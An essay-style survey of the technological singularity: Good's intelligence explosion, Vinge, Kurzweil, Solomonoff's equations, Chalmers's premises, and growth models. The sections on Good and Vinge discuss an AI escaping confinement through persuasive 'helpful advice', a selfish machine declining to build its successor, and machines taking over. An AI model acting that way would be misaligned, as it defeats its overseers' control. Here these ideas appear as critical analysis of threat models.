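# The technological singularity: the intelligence-explosion argument and whether rising complexity defeats human control

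## What the singularity hypothesis says

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence beyond the human level drives change that people can no longer predict or direct. The usual argument for it is that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could do the same again, faster. If this feedback loop is strong enough, years of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) might take months or less, an outcome known as an intelligence explosion. A second argument, often made alongside the first, is that as technical systems grow more complex, the people responsible for them lose the ability to understand, predict and correct them, whether or not an intelligence explosion occurs.

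The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and the theory of computing. Ulam, a fellow mathematician and friend of 25 years, recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology and of changes in how people live. These seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam described the conversation in only one sentence. He did not date it, make clear which of the two men chose the word, or mention thinking machines. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often by going to infinity. At an essential singularity, the function approaches no limit, not even an infinite one. This meaning suits the remark rather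 well, but nothing in the memoir shows that either man used "essential" in its technical sense.

### Three claims under one name

Later writers have used "singularity" for at least three different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, distinguished them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group that supported his work. He called them accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion.

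Accelerating change is the closest of these to what Ulam reported, and its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology, like biological evolution before it, uses the products of each stage to build the next, so progress compounds. He also argued that technologies attract more resources as they become more cost-effective, which speeds progress further. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, and another replaces it. His best evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

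Kurzweil then extended his claim from computing to technology as a whole. He estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling about every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Doubling every decade gives closer to 15,000 years, but Kurzweil also held that the acceleration was itself accelerating. His argument depends mostly on the step from computing to all technology, which is its weaker part because there is no agreed unit for a year of general progress, while computing speed per dollar can be measured. Kurzweil was also clear that his curve never becomes infinite. He used "singularity" to mean the nearly vertical stretch of an exponential, where growth looks like a rupture only to people who cannot keep up with it.

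The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge saw the singularity as essentially a break with what came before. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a moment when "our models must be discarded" and tied it to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge thought von Neumann had still been talking about normal progress. In its strong form, the claim is that we cannot predict the future after smarter-than-human minds appear. As an example, Yudkowsky wrote that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, one would have to play chess at its level. But a weak player can still predict, with some confidence, that Deep Blue will win, so the example doesn't show that the future is entirely unpredictable. Kurzweil similarly replied that human powers of abstraction are good enough to say meaningful things about life after the singularity, even if the details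 are out of reach.

The third claim is the feedback loop, which the British statistician I. J. Good described in 1965 and called an intelligence explosion. Human intelligence has been the source of technology, so a technology that improves on that intelligence can in turn produce better technology. Yudkowsky compared the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

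The three claims support one another in their modest forms but, as Yudkowsky pointed out, conflict in their strong forms. Extending the historical trend in computer chips smoothly to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out such forecasts, and the strong explosion claim, on which progress would outpace the old trend. Evidence for one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence for the others. A century of falling computing costs, for example, is little evidence that machines can speed up their own design. The word "singularity" is most properly used in Vinge's sense, and an intelligence explosion is one way, perhaps not the only one, to reach one.

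### What AI research consumes

The loop's strength depends on the work that goes into it. A modern AI system, or model, is a program that gets most of its abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts a vast set of internal numbers until the program's outputs fit a large body of data. Improving such models takes both science and engineering. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) is a report on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It lists the scientific work as forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting odd results and deciding which ideas deserve computing time. It lists the engineering work as writing the code, keeping experiments from crashing, fixing bugs and assembling datasets.

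All of this uses up three kinds of resource, namely researchers, data and computing power, or "compute". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a group consisting mostly of academic economists, divide the last into three uses:

- Training compute goes into the run that produces the finished model. It has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although good figures become scarce after 2024.
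- Experimental compute goes into trying ideas out. By one estimate that the group cite, experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent.
- Inference compute goes into running models that already exist, including those that help with the research. No laboratory publishes its spending on this, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

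Human input has grown too, with total staff at the leading companies rising two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. An older estimate puts researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of training a model. There is very little public information about spending on data. The labour of AI systems in AI research is the most important input for the feedback loop, but it is also among the worst measured.

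Besides the models themselves, the research produces algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a model of a certain quality took 100 units of compute last year and takes 25 this year, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. The training needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Estimates that cover more of the process are higher, with one ranging up to tenfold a year. If the gains from better algorithms and more chips multiply, a common simplifying assumption, a company that triples its efficiency and quadruples its training compute gets the effect of twelve times the compute.

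Making more chips takes factories, power stations and capital, and chip factories cannot double their output every few weeks. A very fast intelligence explosion would therefore have to come mostly from better algorithms, which can be developed without building anything.

### From automation to infinity

Four different things now tend to run together in discussion, and each is a stronger claim than the one before it.

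The weakest is the automation of AI research. Toner and colleagues use the phrase for any use of AI that speeds up the research, from coding assistants to full automation. Cunningham and colleagues set a threshold. They call research automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost. Companies might still employ people after that point, because of regulation or because they are slow to change.

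Recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, and the successors then do the same. Cunningham and colleagues complain that the term is used inconsistently. Some writers count any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include hammers, while others count only full automation. Neither definition settles whether the loop speeds up or slows down.

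Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. Working out when this happens requires the concept of elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If one per cent more researchers yields 0.4 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.4.

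Now let A stand for the level of algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that its rate of improvement is proportional to A raised to some power p:

dA/dt = c·Aᵖ

Here c is a constant, and p is an elasticity, the percentage rise in the rate of improvement for each one per cent rise in A. After A has doubled, it has twice as far to go to double again, but it moves 2ᵖ times as fast, so the next doubling takes 2/2ᵖ times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes one year, three values of p give three very different histories.

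| Exponent p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | about 75 years | growth continues, at an ever lower percentage rate |
| 1 | equally long | 10 years | steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | about 3.3 years | infinite after about 3.4 years |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time because their lengths (1 year, then 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 and so on) add up to only 3.41 years. When p is above 1, each doubling speeds up the next, but when p is below 1, doublings take longer and longer unless people keep adding researchers and chips.

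In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, p is the sum of the effects of two feedback loops. In the first, past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. The strength of the second loop is the product of the strengths of its links. As a hypothetical example, if 1 per cent more efficiency gives 0.5 per cent more capability, and 1 per cent more capability gives 0.8 per cent more discoveries, the loop adds 0.4 to p. The group's rough calibration puts the real loop somewhat below the threshold, though it is strengthening.

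If p is only slightly above 1, the explosion is slow to arrive. With p = 1.01 and the same first year, the curve takes about 145 years to reach infinity, and for decades nobody could tell it from ordinary exponential growth. A burst of rapid progress is also possible with p below 1. Suppose automation multiplied research effort, and with it the pace of discovery, by ten overnight while p stayed at 0.5. The next doubling would take a tenth of the time it otherwise would, and then the pace would slow again. People who lived through this might well call it an intelligence explosion.

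The last of the four is a finite-time singularity, in which a quantity reaches infinity at a specific date. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this case, which is narrower than the common usage. No real quantity becomes infinite, so an infinity in the equation indicates that the model has left out something that must limit growth before that date.

World population is a well-known example. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a self-accelerating curve (the simplest kind is a plain hyperbola, the case p = 2) to 24 population estimates covering some two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Von Foerster did not really believe in the infinity and used the equation to draw attention to population growth, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*. For a while the curve was more accurate than many demographers'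 forecasts. From around 1993, however, the actual population fell below it, and the birth rate is now slightly under half that of 1960, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The economist Javier Birchenall, cited in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, argues that the mathematics was sound but that the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law.

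An exponent for AI research could change in the same way, most likely because of a shortage of some input that the loop does not produce. How much a shortage matters depends on how easily one input can replace another. This is measured by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a cost-conscious user shifts the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. If the elasticity is above one, plenty of one input can make up for a lack of the other, but if it is below one, the scarce input eventually limits total output, however abundant the other becomes.

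Cunningham and colleagues give an example that can be put into numbers. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary stages, each using 50 units of compute, and that AI can greatly improve the second stage but not the first. Even if the second stage eventually needs no compute, the total falls only from 100 units to 50, so overall efficiency doubles and then stops improving. The elasticity of substitution between the two stages is one half. While the second stage was improving, an observer might have measured an acceleration and wrongly concluded that it would continue. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

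### Two separate questions

Specialists disagree about whether AI capability will run away, which depends on how quickly improvements compound and what bottlenecks slow them. Participants in a workshop described by Toner and colleagues split broadly between those who expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and those who expected slower progress and an early plateau. Toner and colleagues add that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because each camp would interpret the data using its own assumptions about how AI research works.

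The other question is whether complexity defeats control. Complexity here means how many parts and possible states a system has and how densely those parts interact. Control is the ability to direct, correct or stop the system, even when it would otherwise act differently. It usually depends on oversight, in which people, or tools they trust, check what the system does and why. Toner and colleagues list two ways automated research could increase the dangers of AI. It could reduce people's understanding of the process and their control over it, even if progress is slow, and it could leave them less time to react if progress is fast.

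The answer to either question can therefore be yes while the answer to the other is no. Capability might grow rapidly in fields where results remain easy to check, as when a simple program can verify a long mathematical proof that no person could have found. People might also lose control of systems that improve at an ordinary pace, because those systems have too many interacting parts for anyone to follow. As early as 1993, when no machine was improving itself, Vinge suspected that computer networks would have collapsed under their own complexity if their administrators had not helped one another online.

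## The original case: Good in 1965 and Vinge in 1993

I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War and helped to build one of the first electronic computers. He described an intelligence explosion several years before the paper that made the idea known. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) discussed early networks of artificial neurons that could learn simple patterns. Good argued that people could set a good enough machine to design a better one, after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

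In a short chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine to match a human baby would cost many times as much, but one to match a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance far faster than ever before.

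Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so he concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

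The inference is that a machine that designs better than the people who designed it should be able to improve on itself. But a large team would probably have built the machine, and the definition compares it only with individuals. A machine that beats each engineer separately might still be slower than several thousand of them working together. Even if the machine can improve on itself, progress will slow down if each improvement is much harder to find than the last, as it does in the previous section's equation when p is below 1. Philosophers have since reformulated the argument with explicit premises to deal with such gaps.

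In 1962 Good had also noticed that the loop depends on what the machine wants. A selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. A machine that ignores instructions might also decline to build its successor, though disobedience is usually discussed only as a danger to people.

### Cost and control

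The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had objected that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that if people could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. An ordinary machine would compete with people, who are plentiful, while an ultraintelligent one would give its owner abilities that no number of hired people could provide.

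The argument doesn't depend much on the factor of two, because even at a hundred times the cost, a machine that outdid every living scientist would probably be worth the money. It does require that the methods that reach human-level intelligence also lead beyond it. Good's comparison of the ordinary baby with the baby Newton supports this to some extent, because two human brains of similar size and cost can differ greatly in what they achieve. The comparison is weaker support for minds far above Newton's, because there are no examples of them.

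In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat points out that people who quote Good's sentence about the last invention often leave out its final condition, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good therefore expected people to ask the machine how to control it, and did not assume they would already know. The answer is useful only if the machine is honest, and people would need some way of knowing this before they had the answer. The condition can still be met if a modest amount of docility, enough for truthful advice, is easier to secure and check than full control, but Good did not show that it is.

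The paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". In 1998, when Good received an award from the IEEE Computer Society, he wrote a biographical note that was not read out at the ceremony. Barrat later got a copy from Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton. Writing in the third person, Good said that those had been his words during the Cold War and that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

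Barrat presents this as a surprising turn, but Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959. He changed his mind about competition, not about whether the explosion would happen. In 1962 he imagined that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would meet at a summit, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join into one. He wanted there eventually to be only one such oracle, under United Nations control. By 1998 he no longer expected rivalry to resolve itself. The remarks Barrat quotes run to only a few sentences and add no new argument, so they are better evidence of what Good believed than of whether he was right.

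### Solomonoff's infinity point

Good gave no equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, did, and he compared the machines with the whole research community rather than with one clever person. Ray Solomonoff was an American researcher who worked on how machines could learn general rules from examples. He expected that once one machine could match a human problem-solver in several fields, it would take little more than ten years to build ten thousand copies, about enough to match all the world's creative computer scientists. His model then has two quantities:

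- c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counted as 1.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start.

People spend money on artificial researchers at a constant rate R, so the community grows by R·x a year:

dc/dt = R·x

The community's work in turn makes computing cheaper:

(1/x)·dx/dt = A·c

The left side of the second equation is the percentage growth rate of x. Solomonoff chose A = 0.1733 so that a community of size 1 would double the computing power per dollar every four years, roughly the rate he saw in 1985. Together the two equations give:

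dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, it grows at a rate proportional to c², so it follows the same kind of hyperbola as the population curve that reached infinity in 2026. With any positive spending, c reaches infinity at a finite date. If people spend enough each year to buy the equivalent of the whole human community at starting prices (R = 1), this takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half.

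The infinity comes from the second equation, which makes the percentage growth of efficiency proportional to the number of researchers. Twice as many researchers always halve the doubling time, and the hundredth doubling is as easy to find as the first. Suppose instead that a community of a given size adds a fixed amount to efficiency each year, not a fixed percentage:

dx/dt = A·c

Cheaper computing still buys more researchers, who make computing cheaper still, but growth is now only exponential. At a tenth of the full spending rate, the artificial community eventually settles into doubling about every five years and never reaches an infinity point. Solomonoff's choice would fit the historical record if a research community of constant size had produced steady percentage gains. If the community had been growing during that time, the record would suggest that each gain took more work than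 the last.

Like von Foerster, Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally. He thought the critical part of his equations was the continued exponential fall in computing costs. That fall had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he said, we have only faith based on past performance. He settled for growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

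Solomonoff suggested that a scientific community a hundred times larger might present people in a single year with the equivalent of relativity, aircraft, nuclear weapons, computers and the other great novelties of the past century. He hoped that the machines would explain each new technology, and thought people would be foolish to use at all any technology they could not possibly understand. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that people can still refuse a technology without serious harm to themselves.

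### Vinge's essay

Vinge thought they could not. His 1993 essay, written for a NASA symposium, begins with four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself. Having several routes made Vinge more confident, but the first three all rely on better hardware, so they could fail together.

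The hardware trend was also the main basis for Vinge's dates. He said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that combining people with machines was probably an easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He guessed that even in 1993, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks in any written intelligence test.

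Vinge expected the change to be sudden because he saw intelligence as a way to solve problems faster. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection. People can run "what if" simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster than people would make the future as different from the human past as people are from other animals, and they could create still more intelligent machines in even less time.

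If the new minds were just faster human minds, people could in theory work out what they would do, but too late. Vinge called this speedup weak superhumanity and thought that strong superhumanity, a difference in kind, mattered more. He asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. If it would not, human forecasters may lack the necessary concepts as well as the time. Vinge said that science-fiction writers had already met this problem as "an opaque wall across the future".

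The comparison is persuasive in suggesting that we can't foresee the inventions and motives of such minds, but less so in suggesting that we can't foresee anything about them. Vinge did not entirely keep to that broader claim. He predicted that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far higher than speech, and he considered what would happen to the idea of a self once pieces of a mind could be copied and merged.

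Vinge argued against bans on the grounds that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. His argument depends on governments being unable to detect or punish cheating well enough to trust each other. That's plausible if the work takes only clever people and ordinary computers, but less so if it takes vast stocks of specialised chips, which inspectors could count.

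Vinge criticised Good for not pursuing the most disturbing consequence of his own argument, that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or robins. If so, the winner of a race to build one could not use it as a tool, and governments that believed this would have much less reason to race. The argument that competitors will race still works if they profit from the earlier steps, each of which is useful and controllable, and nobody knows which step will be the last safe one.

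### Two arguments against control

If people cannot stop such machines, they might still confine them. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had argued that people could keep superhuman devices under restrictions and examine their results before using them. Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He compared the machine to a person locked in a house, with limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over a period of years, as the prisoner experiences time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

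At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about 32 seconds of the keepers' time, and a century takes 53 minutes. A keeper who spends one minute typing a message gives the prisoner nearly two years to prepare for it.

The story assumes that the prisoner wants to get out, as a human would, but a machine might not. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a slightly different version of the same essay, accepted that a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one with an evolutionary past of "fang and talon". This weakens the analogy but doesn't defeat it, because a machine with ordinary goals might still find that it could pursue them better outside.

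The machine's speed advantage is also smaller than it looks, because thinking faster doesn't bring in evidence any faster. The machine learns about its confinement and its keepers only from what they send in, and they send it at human speed. Keepers who asked one narrow question and then switched the machine off would be in a far stronger position than keepers who talked to it for months.

They would also get less out of it, and this is the strongest part of the argument. A machine whose advice nobody follows is safe but useless, and keepers who follow more of the advice will tend to overtake those who follow less. Confinement then fails for much the same reason as a ban. How badly it fails depends on how much the keepers have to take on trust. The machine has little room to trick them with a proof that can be checked mechanically, but a great deal with a plan for running an economy.

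Building rules into the machine's mind, like the laws Isaac Asimov invented for his fictional robots, would remove the need to confine it. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. This argument doesn't depend on the machine thinking faster than people. Vinge treats safety as a restraint on a mind that would otherwise do something else, so every gain in safety reduces the machine's ability. Good's idea in 1959 was different, because a machine that aims to serve people isn't held back by serving them. Vinge's argument doesn't address whether anyone can give a machine such an aim and confirm that it has it.

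It also matters who pays for accidents. Suppose an unrestricted machine earns its owner 100 a year and causes expected damage of 30, while a rule-bound machine earns 90 and causes none. If the owner bears only 5 of the damage and strangers bear the rest, the unrestricted machine is the better buy, netting the owner 95 against 90. If the owner must pay for all of it, the unrestricted machine nets only 70, and the rule-bound machine is the better buy. So competition favors dangerous machines when harm falls on other people or when buyers underestimate it. Both conditions are common, but governments can change them. Extinction is a harder case because nobody would be left to claim compensation.

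### How it might not happen

Good's dates have passed without an ultraintelligent machine. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that people would build one within the twentieth century. Solomonoff's hardware costs put the starting point of his curve around 2025 and its infinity point around 2036. In a postscript he said that a brain's worth of hardware might cost three to ten times his estimate, which would mean a delay of 6 to 13 years at his rate of progress. But he also thought he might have overestimated the size of machine needed to match the whole community by at least as much. No machine yet surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but Vinge's prediction hasn't failed, because his 25-year window runs until the end of 2030.

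Vinge also considered how the singularity might fail to happen. At a 1992 workshop, a minority of participants believed that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave computers short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If this last group was right, Vinge wrote, there might never be a singularity, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because of "our inability to automate the complexity of the design work".

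As the number of parts on a chip increases, designers depend more on software to arrange them. If the software cannot keep up, designers cannot produce the next generation of chips, and the better software that would have run on those chips doesn't arrive either. Good's loop would then fail early because machines were not good enough at helping to design machines. People would have very powerful hardware but no way to improve it further. Vinge thought this would probably look like a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress.

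Vinge (2007) returned to the subject in a talk to the Long Now Foundation, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but he also described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which people never work out how to "do the software". Projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise the failure. Large attempts at total automation also fail. Human air-traffic controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at the same moment. Customers then stop asking for better chips because nobody can use them properly, manufacturers slow down, and hardware stops improving even though it has not reached a physical limit.

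In 1993 the problem was that people could not design the chips, and in 2007 it was that they could not write programs worth running on them. In both cases, complexity would prevent the explosion itself. Good had raised a similar possibility in a 1962 note, wondering whether a brain above a certain size, real or artificial, would face "insuperable problems of organisation", as companies and countries do when they grow too large. He preferred other explanations for the limits of human intelligence and thought it "odds on" that machines had no such ceiling. Later critics called this kind of limit a complexity brake.

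Rising complexity could therefore strengthen or weaken the case for a singularity. If machines can handle it and people cannot, the explosion can go ahead and people lose control of it. If neither can, progress stalls, although people may still be living with automatic systems they cannot manage, like the one in the aircraft example. Evidence that engineers no longer understand their systems fits either outcome, so telling the two apart requires knowing whether machines handle the complexity any better than the engineers do.

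So far the Age of Failed Dreams has not arrived, and the rapid growth in training compute shows that demand has not collapsed. Developers got round much of the software problem by training their systems instead of writing out every instruction. On this subject, Good's forecasts were much more accurate than his dates. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought people would train it rather like a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement. In another note to the 1962 chapter, he remarked that we tend to say a machine has made a judgement when its designers and programmers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. He added that reinforcement was liable to produce such judgements. Training has let developers build systems that are too complex to write by hand and whose decisions they often cannot explain.

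## The philosophical argument and its premises

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers tried to close the gaps in Good's reasoning by writing it out as numbered premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses that word for what most writers call an intelligence explosion, and he defines three levels of machine. "AI", in his narrow sense, is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every step of the argument, which runs as follows:

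1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a ban. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is more cautious than Good's or Vinge's. Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Because the argument allows decades for the step to superintelligence, a machine that got there after forty years of steady improvement would satisfy the conclusion. The claim that years of progress would take only months needs a separate argument.

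For the first premise, Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation, a simulation of the brain detailed enough to behave roughly as the original does. If the brain is a machine and people eventually learn to simulate it this closely, the simulation will be as intelligent as a person, at least if intelligence is a matter of behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it much faster. He later gave this argument less weight. *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012), which responds to 26 commentaries, discusses Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's point that intelligence might be an extremely rare accident. Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live where it did evolve, so our own existence is weak evidence of how hard it was.

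The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers assumes they will use an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't make their children more intelligent by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Learning algorithms probably are extendible. Developers have relied mostly on machine learning, and better algorithms and more compute have repeatedly given them more capable systems, so the premise looks at least as plausible now as it did in 2010. It could still fail if human intelligence is at or near an upper limit, but it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently stopped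 just there.

### The proportionality thesis

The argument depends most on its third premise. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creators by some amount, δ. If it can build a machine at least δ more intelligent than itself, and each later machine can do the same, enough steps will lead to superintelligence. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". For example, a designer 10 per cent more intelligent than another must be able to build a machine at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best the other can build.

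A gain of 10 per cent in every generation compounds without limit. Chalmers contrasts this with gains that halve each time. Other patterns fall in between, such as gains that shrink to a half, a third and then a quarter of the first.

| Gain in successive generations | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%… | 2.6 times the start | about 13,800 times | no limit |
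| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | 1.33 times | 1.67 times | no limit, but the first doubling takes about 620 generations |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | levels off about 21% above the start |

If the gains halve with each generation, even infinitely many generations of self-improvement produce a machine only 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. That machine might be remarkable, but its advantage would be far smaller than the gap between people and mice. Growth in the middle row has no ceiling, but for practical purposes it is almost as disappointing. Chalmers's argument doesn't require proportional gains to continue forever, though. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase in intelligence, 49 generations of 10 per cent gains are enough.

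He offered little evidence that it would last even that long. His main example was that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person let Alan Turing design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, whereas the thesis has to hold over many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, and that it isn't obvious Turing's machines could design anything. I think both objections succeed, and the example shows at most that returns can be high at one moment.

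Chalmers accepts that the proportionality thesis is where the argument could fail. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out such a series, because every step must be at least δ. This is correct, but it leaves open whether a machine capable of the next full step will always exist. Chalmers called proportionality "the key issue" and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

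A teacher in one of his audiences at Berkeley used an analogy to show why the form of Good's argument isn't enough. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, presumably because a better teacher does not reliably produce pupils who are better teachers by the same margin, and because human brains can absorb only so much. AI designers can change the brain as well as the lessons. That difference is important, but it is a fact about AI that someone has to establish separately.

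The percentages are also a problem because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore replaces general intelligence with two capacities. The first, such as programming ability, must amplify itself, and the second, such as scientific reasoning, must be one people care about and rise along with the first. This makes the argument more exact but adds a way for it to fail, which Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle, because programming ability might explode while most other abilities do not.

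That worry has become more practical as companies have concentrated on coding and AI research. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) questions the usual inference that automating AI research would soon lead to superintelligence in every field. Chalmers would answer that a very good designer need not be good at everything, because it could build other systems that are. This answer works well for fields where the designer can tell a better system from a worse one, but less well for fields such as diplomacy, where feedback is slow and people disagree about what counts as success.

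### How long a generation takes

Proportionality specifies how much each generation gains but not how long a generation takes. The 49 generations take 49 years if each lasts a year, but only about four years if each lasts a month. Chalmers therefore adds a speed explosion, an idea he credits to Solomonoff and Yudkowsky. Suppose each machine takes two years of its own working time to design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. The first generation takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations fit into four years.

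In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) shows how much this depends on the generations getting shorter. He defines generation time as the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. If this time has any minimum above zero, only finitely many generations fit in before a given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability cannot reach infinity by then, however fast the gains grow. If instead the generation times shrink quickly enough that their sum is finite, even a fixed gain per generation leads to infinite capability in a finite time. The smooth growth equation in the first section hides this dependence on generation time because it treats every improvement as taking effect immediately.

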